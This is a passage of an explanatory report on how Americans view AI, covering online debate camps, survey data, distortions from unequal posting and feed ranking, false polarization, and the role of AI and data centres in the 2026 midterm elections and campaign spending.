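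Newer studies may show more. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment scheduled for August 21 to November 1, 2026, asks people to reflect on different parts of their identity, including their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organisations. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes Magistro's plan to track the four belief groups over 18 months, in four surveys of 2,000 people each. To learn whether Substituters become Democrats or the reverse, researchers would need to question the same people each time.

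## Why online debate about AI can mislead about public opinion

People who argue about AI online often accuse one another of worrying about the wrong danger. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, sorted them into three camps. "Doomers", such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, think AI may end the world. "Boosters", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, think AI may save the world and fear that panic and overregulation will get in the way. "Realists", such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, care most about present harms, especially those that powerful companies and governments inflict on everyone else with AI.

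Any two camps can ally against the third. Doomers and realists think boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters think talk of extinction is a distraction. Doomers and boosters both expect AI to advance very quickly and think realists refuse to see it. In a 2023 public debate, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI research does not pose an existential threat. LeCun expected engineers to solve the problems, while Mitchell doubted that AI would become so dangerous in the near term.

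Readers of the post objected that the three camps leave out the heads of the leading AI companies, who call AI dangerous while building it. Another reader noticed that the camps also leave out people who think AI will bring neither great benefits nor great harm. These people have little reason to join the argument, so anyone following it will rarely meet them.

### The camps in a representative survey

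The public doesn't seem to divide into these camps. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults for the second wave of Pulse, its repeated survey of public attitudes. It asked 2,818 of them to rate their agreement, from −3 to +3, with statements close to the camps' positions.

| Statement | Main point | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Problems such as biased algorithms and violations of privacy are a concern | 1.4 |
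| AI poses significant danger | AI could cause severe harm | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | Ethical problems deserve more attention than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI acceleration | Developers should move faster to gain AI's benefits instead of focusing on its risks | −0.3 |

Each person saw only one of the two ethics statements. People who agreed with the one they saw also tended to agree with warnings of severe danger, even when the statement put ethics ahead of speculative harms, which is roughly what realists tell doomers. If the public had split into the online camps, people who cared about ethics should have tended to reject those warnings. Rethink suspects that advocates treat the two concerns as separate and most other people don't.

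People who agreed with the statements about ethics and danger were less likely to agree with acceleration. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, would also make answers about ethics and danger rise together, but it would have made those people more likely to agree with acceleration.

The average of −0.3 for acceleration could mean that most people had mild views or that they were split. Rethink estimated that more than two-thirds of adults would rate the statements about risk above the one about acceleration, so a sizeable minority might not. Adults aged 18 to 24 and Asian Americans leaned slightly towards acceleration on average. In the same survey, 56% said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, so many people who agree that AI is dangerous must spend little time thinking about it.

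### How a feed comes to differ from the population

A social media feed doesn't represent the whole population, partly because many people don't have an account. In a survey of 5,511 adults in the first half of 2026, Pew Research Center found that 84% used YouTube, 37% used TikTok and 18% used X, formerly Twitter. X was more popular with adults under 30 (31%) than with those 65 and over (7%), and with men (23%) than with women (14%). Platforms associated with one political side are smaller still. Pew's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) reports that 4% of adults used Bluesky and 3% used Truth Social.

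These differences may matter less than they seem to. The population has about as many women as men, so about 38% of X's American users are women. In Pew's February survey, women were 7 points more likely than men to expect AI to harm society. If X's users otherwise resembled other Americans, the shortage of women would therefore lower the share of pessimists on X by only about one percentage point.

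Most people with accounts hardly ever post about politics, which causes a much larger distortion. Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* analyzed 959,254 tweets that 942 American adults posted between May 2020 and May 2021. The sample came from a panel that Pew recruits at random, and a trained classifier picked out the political tweets. The typical user posted three political tweets that year, while a quarter of users wrote 99% of them. About a quarter of American adults used Twitter at the time, so roughly 6% of adults wrote nearly all the political tweets.

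Pew Research Center also found that people aged 50 and over, who made up 24% of users, wrote 78% of the political tweets. Among all users, 41% said a lot of what they saw was political, but only 12% said the same of what they posted.

Other research finds similar concentration. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that the most active 10% of users produce over 90% of online political content. On Reddit, 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months, and those accounts wrote 33% of everything on the site, according to figures in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025). On average, those accounts therefore posted about 16 times as much as the others.

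Frequent posters are more partisan than other people, so unequal posting can distort the balance of opinion online. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used national election surveys to compare how often people posted about politics with how warmly they felt towards each party. On both Facebook and Twitter (now X), people who liked their own party and disliked the other posted most. Between 2020 and 2024, political posting fell in every group, but the link between posting and partisan hostility grew stronger, especially on X.

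Törnberg also found that the mix of people posting on a platform can change much faster than the mix of people using it. When he weighted Twitter (now X) users by how often they said they posted, Democratic voters led by about 45 points in 2020. By 2024, Republicans had a small majority, a swing of nearly 50 points, although slightly more of the platform's users were still Democrats. Someone who used posts to measure public opinion would have seen a large shift to the right, but much of the change came from Democrats posting less.

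### A worked example

Differences in posting habits can make a moderate public look split. Suppose that among 100 people, five hate AI, five love it and 90 have milder views. If the ten people with extreme views each write 20 posts a month and everyone else writes one, those ten will write 200 of the 290 posts.

| | Detest AI | Milder views | Adore AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Posts per person | 20 | 1 | 20 |
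| Total posts | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Share of all posts | 34% | 31% | 34% |

In this example, the two extremes make up 10% of the people but write 200 of the 290 posts, or 69%. The assumed difference in activity, with each person at the extremes posting 20 times as often as each other person, is modest compared with Pew's Twitter data, in which members of the most active quarter wrote about 300 times as many political tweets, on average, as other users.

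DiMaggio and colleagues used kurtosis to detect two opposed groups. If detesting AI counts as 1 on a five-point scale, milder views as 3 and adoring AI as 5, the kurtosis of the people's views is +7, which indicates that opinion is concentrated in the middle. The kurtosis of the posts is −1.55, close to −2, the value for a population split in two. A researcher who analysed the posts correctly but treated them as a sample of the public would conclude that these 100 people were deeply polarized.

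Unlike opinion in the example, real opinion on AI is asymmetrical, with more people at the worried end than at the enthusiastic end. Unequal posting would therefore exaggerate hostility to AI as well as division over it.

### Ranking and quotation

Most platforms rank posts by how likely users are to click, reply or share, rather than showing them in chronological order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared tweets that Twitter's ranking had selected with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. The ranked tweets scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on both partisanship and hostility towards the other side. If scores follow a bell curve, a tweet from the ranked feed would be more partisan than one from the chronological feed about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if ranking made no difference.

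The effect on any one tweet is small, but people read many tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, so the effect for a typical user could be different.

Social media ranking may promote angry posts more than political ones. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that Twitter's ranked feed, before the platform became X, gave more visibility to accounts that posted agitating material. Political accounts gained less visibility than non-political ones. If the same holds for AI, a furious post about a chatbot could reach more people than a calm one about AI law.

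In the worked example, suppose that ranking shows each extreme post to twice as many people as each mild one. Extreme posts would then rise from 69% to 82% (400/490) of what people see.

Journalists may narrow the range again by choosing whom to quote. A reporter who wants balance could quote one person who detests AI and one who adores it, and leave out the majority whose views fall in between. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in coverage of AI. Lee and colleagues suggest that negative news coverage makes small hostile groups online more noticeable, but they did not test this.

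### What studies of AI posts found

Researchers have collected posts about AI from several platforms, and their results differ so much that no single correction could make them a measure of public opinion.

Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* analysed about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026 with more than two billion views. The newsletter's researchers searched for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI, transcribed the videos, and had language models classify each by topic and attitude to AI. They checked the classifications against samples they had read themselves, and gave more weight to topics with more views.

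Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one. Memes and visual effects made up 43% of the content that embraced AI, careers and productivity 25%, and demonstrations of creative tools 15%. Scientific breakthroughs, which AI companies often promise, made up 1%. Among the critical videos, the largest topics were the theft of creative work (22%), deepfakes and misinformation (19%), job losses (13%) and a general hatred of AI (13%). Existential risk accounted for 8%, often in clips of well-known figures such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Since critical videos were about a quarter of the total, existential risk made up about 2% of everything the researchers classified.

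The three-to-one ratio is a poor measure of approval. Someone who posts a clip of dancing pandas has used AI but has not expressed an opinion about it. Leaving out memes and effects would reduce the ratio to about 3 × 0.57 = 1.7 to one, assuming the ratio and the topic shares are weighted the same way. Readers of the newsletter also pointed out that views don't show approval, because people scroll past videos or watch them to mock them. A video with two million views and hostile comments still counted as favourable. The choice of keywords could also have affected the ratio.

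Reddit gives the opposite impression. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI companies and their products, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model identified which products each post mentioned and whether the post was positive, negative or neutral about them. Of the posts it classified, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. On 150 posts that three people had also labelled, the model generally agreed with the majority label, with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

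The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%. Because the two companies sell similar products, these opposite trends suggest that the posts did not reflect a general fear of AI.

Some of the anger came from people who liked AI a great deal. When OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users protested because they had lost something they depended on, and some felt they had lost a friend. A classifier can correctly mark such a post as negative about GPT-5, but counting the writer as an opponent of AI would be a mistake. People also have more reason to visit a product's forum when the product breaks than when it works.

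*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), the Twitter study that covered the most people, shows how the tone of a debate can change when its participants change. It analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 and February 1, 2023. It classified each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT and identified users' occupations and countries.

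People in jobs that rely on programming and mathematics tended to join the discussion early and were more positive, while people in jobs that rely on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical over those two months mainly because sceptics joined, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

For example, if 70 of the first 100 people to post about AI are favourable and 40 of the next 100 are, the favourable share falls from 70% to 55% even though no one has changed their mind. Most studies of online sentiment report only the overall share, so readers can't tell whether people have become less enthusiastic or different people have started posting. Pollsters avoid this problem by drawing a new sample of the whole population for each poll.

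Rauchfleisch and colleagues point out that Twitter attracted technology professionals, academics and people who work in the media. That made it useful for studying how those groups reacted to ChatGPT, but unsuitable for measuring what the public thought.

### Prominent voices and the public

The people who dominate public discussion of AI also have different concerns from everyone else. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compared 330 American adults with the 100 people on TIME magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. The researchers call these company founders, scholars, artists and policymakers "influencers". They recruited the 330 adults through Prolific to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, and identified each influencer's hopes and fears from TIME's interviews.

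The public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits in it, while the influencers emphasised regulation and saw many benefits. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influencers talk about regulation to deflect attention from their interest in making money. Their comparison can't establish that motive, because the influencers and the adults on Prolific answered different questions. TIME's journalists adapted each interview to the person's achievements, so someone who works on AI policy would naturally have talked about rules.

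Academics, younger influencers and those who weren't billionaires had views closer to the public's. But women and people of colour on TIME's list often held different views from their counterparts in the sample, so a more diverse set of experts would not necessarily represent the public better.

TikTok and YouTube videos suggest that Americans favour AI by three to one, while Reddit posts suggest that they oppose it by nearly two to one. In Pew's 2026 poll of American adults, people who were mainly concerned about AI outnumbered those who were mainly excited by nearly six to one, and many were equally concerned and excited. The videos overrepresent approval because people who make things with AI post their work. The Reddit posts overrepresent customers with complaints, and the people writing them are judging particular products rather than AI as a whole.

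### Paid, automated and organised posts

One person with many accounts could distort a feed much more easily than a real movement could. If someone added ten automated accounts to the invented population of 100, and each wrote 20 posts attacking AI, hostile posts would rise from 34% of the total (100 of 290) to 61% (300 of 490) without anyone changing their mind.

It is much less clear whether this has happened to the debate about AI on any scale. The four studies of AI posts and prominent voices don't document a paid or automated campaign, but none of them set out to detect one. Free Systems sorted videos by attitude and topic rather than by who had paid for them, so a sponsored demonstration of an AI tool would have counted as "embracing" AI, just like a video by an enthusiastic customer. This could matter most for the videos on productivity and creative tools, because companies sell both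 kinds of tool.

Free Systems found organised activity among opponents of AI-generated art, who share hashtags such as #noAI and #stopAIart, encourage one another to commission human artists, and coordinate requests for platforms to take down AI content. Coordination can make a group look larger than it is. But these seem to be real people campaigning for something they believe in, so their posts are better evidence of strong feeling than paid posts would be.

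### False polarization

Online argument can also affect what people believe about one another. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argued in a 2024 review that opinions on social media often look more extreme than those offline and give people a false idea of what is normal (abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic*). Researchers use the term "false polarization" for the belief that two groups are further apart than they are.

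Lee and colleagues showed one way such mistakes arise. In three studies with 1,090 Americans, people estimated on average that 41% of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, when the true figure was 3.1%. They were much more accurate about how much these accounts wrote, estimating 38% of all content in the first study, when the true figure was 33%. People seem to notice roughly how much content comes from hostile accounts but greatly overestimate how many people write it.

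The size of the error depends on the definition of "toxic". The 3.1% includes only accounts that posted comments that software predicted nine in ten people would find toxic. If five in ten were enough, 33% of accounts would qualify, and people's estimates would be only about 8 points too high. But participants had read the stricter definition, and they were good at recognising which sample comments met it.

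Correcting the mistake helped a little. In an experiment with 611 people, one group learned the true figures and another read about Reddit's history. Those who learned the true figures felt more positive and thought the country was in less moral decline, but they did not become less cynical about other people or more trusting of human nature.

Partisans make similar errors about each other's opinions. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American Partisans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity of Other Partisans’ Policy Attitudes*, gave people 20 tokens, each representing a Democrat or a Republican, to place on an 11-point scale of opinion on gun control, border control or abortion. The spread of the tokens showed how much variety people imagined within a party, which a single guess about the "average Republican" can't show. Across five studies, people underestimated the variety of opinion within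 the parties.

The two parties may not misjudge each other equally. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans for their views on buying environmentally friendly products, and how they thought a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by about 1.5 standard deviations, enough to mistake moderate supporters for opponents. Republicans' error about Democrats was about a sixth as large. Chatbots playing typical party members gave more extreme answers than real partisans did, but the Republican chatbot's answers were still much closer to Republicans' actual views than Democrats' guesses were.

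In another experiment, talking with a chatbot made the parties seem closer, but only temporarily. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a member of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured how far apart participants thought the parties were on that issue, and compared each group with participants whose chatbot posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them.

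People saw about 19% less distance between the parties after talking to someone from the other party who agreed with them, and about 9% less after talking to someone from their own party who disagreed. Their own opinions on the issue hardly changed. When 1,627 of them answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared, perhaps because a single surprising conversation has little effect compared with a month of ordinary politics.

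No published study seems to have measured directly whether Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other's views on AI. The closest evidence comes from an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that asked people to compare Harris and Trump on various issues. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", more than on any other issue. This suggests that many people don't yet see AI as an issue that divides the parties, but it doesn't show what they think ordinary members of the other party believe. Rethink asked in 2023 about other Americans' fear of extinction, which people overestimated by only a few points, but the question did not mention party.

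Researchers could easily adapt the token method to AI. Based on Pew's 2026 results, an accurate placement would put about ten of the 20 Republican tokens under "more concerned", eight under "both equally" and two under "more excited". For Democratic tokens, the split would be about eleven, seven and two. If Democrats placed most of the Republican tokens under "more excited", researchers would have found false polarization.

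### When online argument is informative

Online posts could still show where opinion is heading. Free Systems calls them a "leading indicator", because people come across AI in their feeds and start forming opinions there before pollsters ask about it.

Social media feeds can sometimes change political opinions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned active X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed. Neither switch changed how hostile people were towards the other party.

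That result supports the idea that online argument can lead opinion, but *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites research in which showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not measurably change their attitudes. The experiment on X also concerned politics in general, so it can't show whether posts about AI change what people think of AI.

Online debate has a mixed record of anticipating public opinion on AI. Tweets about ChatGPT became more critical between November 2022 and February 2023, and concern about AI in Pew's polls had risen sharply by the following summer. The tweets may have been an early sign of that rise, although the spread of ChatGPT could have caused both changes. By contrast, opposition to data centres clearly increased in polls during 2026, but energy and data centres made up only 6% of the critical content on TikTok and YouTube. Someone relying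 on those videos would have expected strong opposition to AI art instead.

Online debate is a better guide to how strongly people feel, which many polls record poorly, than to how many people hold each view. The survey company Verasight found that 51% of Americans agreed that AI would improve their daily life and 49% disagreed. Democrats (48%) and Republicans (53%) agreed at similar rates. But 23% of respondents disagreed strongly, while only 10% agreed strongly. If only people with strong views posted, and all posted equally often, 70% of the posts would be negative. Those posts would misrepresent the overall split but correctly show that people who disagreed felt more strongly, which a headline reporting only the 51% to 49% result would leave out.

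People with strong feelings also tend to do more about them. In Pew's Twitter study, 46% of those who posted more than ten political tweets in the year had given money to a political campaign or cause, compared with 21% of other users, and 20% had volunteered, compared with 8%. These figures date from 2021 and cover politics in general, but if people who post about AI behave similarly, politicians may hear from them far out of proportion to their numbers.

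## Whether worry about AI decides votes

Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but far fewer rank it among the government's most urgent tasks. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks people to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 7% chose AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and living costs, 44% the economy and jobs, and 41% healthcare.

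Between December and October, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose by six points to 66%, while 12% wanted less. The share who ranked AI among their top five priorities tripled, so most of the people who newly ranked it there had probably wanted more regulation already.

AI looks more important in other polls because they let people call any number of issues important. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just below gun policy. The shares for all 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them very important.

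Democratic voters were 20 points more likely than Republican voters to call AI very important (54% and 34%). Some of that gap has little to do with AI, since Democrats rated 12 of the 16 issues higher than Republicans did, and their ratings averaged 13 points higher across all 16. Gallup found the same tendency in October, as Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

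In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). Only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% called data centres a crucial factor and another 33% called them a major one, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

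| What people said about the issue | AI or data centres | Prices or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top five priorities (Navigator Research, October) | 21% (AI) | 61% |
| Very important to their vote (Pew Research Center, October) | 44% (AI) | 84% |
| Crucial to their vote (AP Voter Poll, November) | About 25% (AI) | About 50% |
| Crucial or major factor in their vote (NBC and AP polls, November) | 56% (data centres) | About 90% |

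A headline saying that more than half of voters cast their ballots partly over data centres is accurate, but nearly everyone cited the cost of living when asked the same kind of question.

### How a small group can outweigh a large majority

A legislator who sides with the majority can still lose votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a district and, in the same proportions as Navigator's October poll, 660 want more AI regulation and 120 want less. If 5% of the supporters would choose a candidate on this issue alone, backing a bill to regulate AI gains the legislator 33 votes. If 40% of the opponents would do so, the legislator loses 48. Supporters outnumber opponents by 5.5 to one, so backing the bill loses more votes than it gains whenever opponents are more than 5.5 times as likely to vote on the issue.

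Among ordinary voters, however, critics of AI seem to be more determined than its supporters. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) matched respondents to official voting records and found that 50% of 2024 nonvoters wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 59% of general election voters and 71% of primary voters.

Feelings about data centres are even more lopsided. In a Pew survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders who support building data centres nearby (43% disliked them a lot), while 8% liked them (3% a lot). Among Republican voters, 26% disliked such leaders a lot, 6% liked them a lot and 42% did not care either way. Gallup asked about the data centres themselves, and Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports that seven in ten adults were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed.

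The small, determined group on the other side is mainly companies and investors, whose influence comes from money and access to lawmakers. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* explains that a federal law must pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto. Opponents have an easier task because they need to win at only one of those stages, and in the Senate 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill.

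### The data centre votes of November 3

Local ballots remove most of those obstacles, because residents vote directly on one subject. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres by CNBC's count, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers*. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters declined to require extra review of industrial projects. Some trackers counted a few more measures, with similar results.

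| Place | What voters decided | Share for restriction or against data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | A ban on data centres that use over 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Sunbury, Ohio | A ban on large facilities | 79% |
| Perry, Ohio | Restrictions on development | 87% |
| Oxford County, Maine | A 180-day halt to development and permits | 76% |
| Morgan, Illinois | Advice to county officials to impose restrictions | 88% |
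| Cumberland County, New Jersey | Whether there is support for data centres in one township | 87% |

The Ohio figures come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) and the others from Talking Points Memo. The measures varied in severity. One in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Others were temporary or only advisory. The Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, argued that voters were "demanding better terms" rather than rejecting data centres, a description that fits a six-month pause better than the Kansas ban.

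These votes came from a small and unusual part of the country. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on 47 measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure, and 77% of the votes favoured restriction (*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*). Nationwide, 76% of voters told NBC they would oppose a data centre in their community. The match is probably partly luck, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026), and residents are most likely to start one where opposition is already strong.

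Results can depend heavily on which places are chosen. In a statewide Ohio poll that Ohio Northern University published in October, 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and caps on power use, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Support for restriction was more than 20 points higher in Trenton, Sunbury and Perry.

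None of the measures was a vote on AI itself, and opponents mostly gave other reasons for their votes. Isabel Nissley, who covered the Ohio campaigns for WVXU, heard mainly about electricity bills, followed by noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI or its makers in 13% and utility costs in 10%. Together, the three local or environmental reasons came up about four times as often as distrust of AI.

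Views of AI still matter to some extent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would help society were more open to a data centre nearby than those who expected harm. This may be because people who dislike AI are quicker to believe that a data centre will raise their bills, or because a fight over a local project turns people against AI. In the AI Policy Institute's forced choice, support for a local ban also fell when the alternative came with AI rules. The ballots are therefore strong evidence that people will vote against data centres nearby, but they only weakly indicate how many people fear AI itself.

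### AI in the midterm races

Concern about AI can help people choose between candidates only if they see a difference between the candidates on the issue. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) found in February that 81% of likely voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails on AI, while 6% preferred no regulation. Few candidates would campaign on a position with so little support, so most could say they agreed with the majority.

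A New York Times/Siena poll in September found that 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Democrats led on every other issue in the poll, including the economy by 7 points and the cost of living by 8. On AI, men favoured Republicans by 14 points, women favoured Democrats by 6, and voters under 30 favoured Democrats by 32.

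Voters saw a clearer difference on data centres. President Trump defended them, while many Democrats campaigned against them. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe how two Democrats used unease about data centres to help unseat Republican incumbents: Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas. One of Brown's advertisements called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Hinojosa's opponent, Greg Abbott, had called Texas the future "epicenter of AI development" before he promised to stop issuing permits. Some candidates campaigned on AI itself, including Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat after making his work writing a Colorado AI law central to his campaign.

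Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and many commentators credited the issue of data centres. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 successful congressional candidates who had called for a national moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. Because this count includes only winners, it doesn't show whether calling for a moratorium helped. To find out, one would also need to know how many candidates called for one and lost, and how Democrats in similar districts did without calling for one.

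The researchers in Talking Points Memo came closer to testing whether worry about AI decides votes. Among people who opposed data centres in August, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic traits. But people who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres, as the theory of elite cues predicts. Anger at Trump or at high prices could also have led people both to oppose data centres and to favour the Democrat.

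Exit polls show that opinion and votes were only loosely connected. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still mainly voted for Republicans. In CBS News' exit poll results (2026), voters chose the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, and about six in ten said Trump was a factor in their House vote.

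Asking people whether an issue was "crucial" also doesn't show how they would have voted without it. Suppose the 23% in NBC's national poll applied to Ohio. If one in ten of those voters switched from Husted to Brown because of data centres, 2.3% of the electorate changed sides and the margin moved by 4.6 points. Brown won by 4.9. If all of them would have chosen the same candidate anyway, data centres changed nothing. The exit poll would look the same in both cases. The election result can't distinguish them either, because each voter had only one vote to cover prices, the Iran war, Trump and everything else.

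### Money for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 campaign. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name) supports stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million Public First's political arm had raised came from Anthropic.

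| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |

These figures, from NDTV Profit, are weak evidence that opponents of regulation did better, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, often people with little record on AI, who would probably have won without its help. Two of its races were also undecided at the time of the count.

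The clearest contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

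Neither result is strong evidence of what voters think of AI, partly because voters may not have known that AI was at stake. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Texas Republican called him a Trump conservative and praised "American technology investment" but did not mention AI directly.

Both networks spent most of their money in primaries. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports an Intercept analysis that found that, by late October, they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept's reporter, Matt Sledge, thought they had pulled back once they saw how the public felt about AI and data centres. Leading the Future may also have had a more practical reason. According to UA.News' *AI-linked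 committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, it expected its money to do more for candidates' name recognition in primaries.

Winning candidates have not always adopted their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. He then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

### Whether talk of extinction moves people to act

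Campaigners who want stricter rules disagree about how to turn worry into political pressure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, take the danger of extinction seriously but argue that warning people about it fails for three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with events that resemble nothing in their lives. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after prominent researchers signed a public warning in 2023. Searches about AI regulation rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

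In October 2025, a survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them would make people act. Respondents only judged the messages. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, few of the people who said they would sign a petition did so. An average score can also hide a committed minority. If 10 of 100 people find a message the most compelling of four and 50 find it the least compelling, it will score badly, but those 10 may be the ones who write to their representatives.

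Events in 2026 support Trippenbach and colleagues' general argument more than they support their ranking of themes. Voters turned out against data centres near their homes that might raise their electricity bills, as the researchers would expect. But the researchers had not tested electricity bills or data centres, and their best-performing theme, jobs, did not lead to a comparable set of ballots. Their focus groups suggest why. Participants cared deeply about work but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

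The timing of AI's rise as a priority is harder to reconcile with their argument. The share who told Navigator that AI was a top-five priority rose by 4 points in the eight months to August, then by 10 points in the next two months, as Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. The election campaign over data centres was also intensifying, so the warnings may not have caused the rise. Navigator's question about concerns doesn't settle the cause, because the most commonly chosen category, which 44% placed in their top two, combined threats to humanity with scams, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

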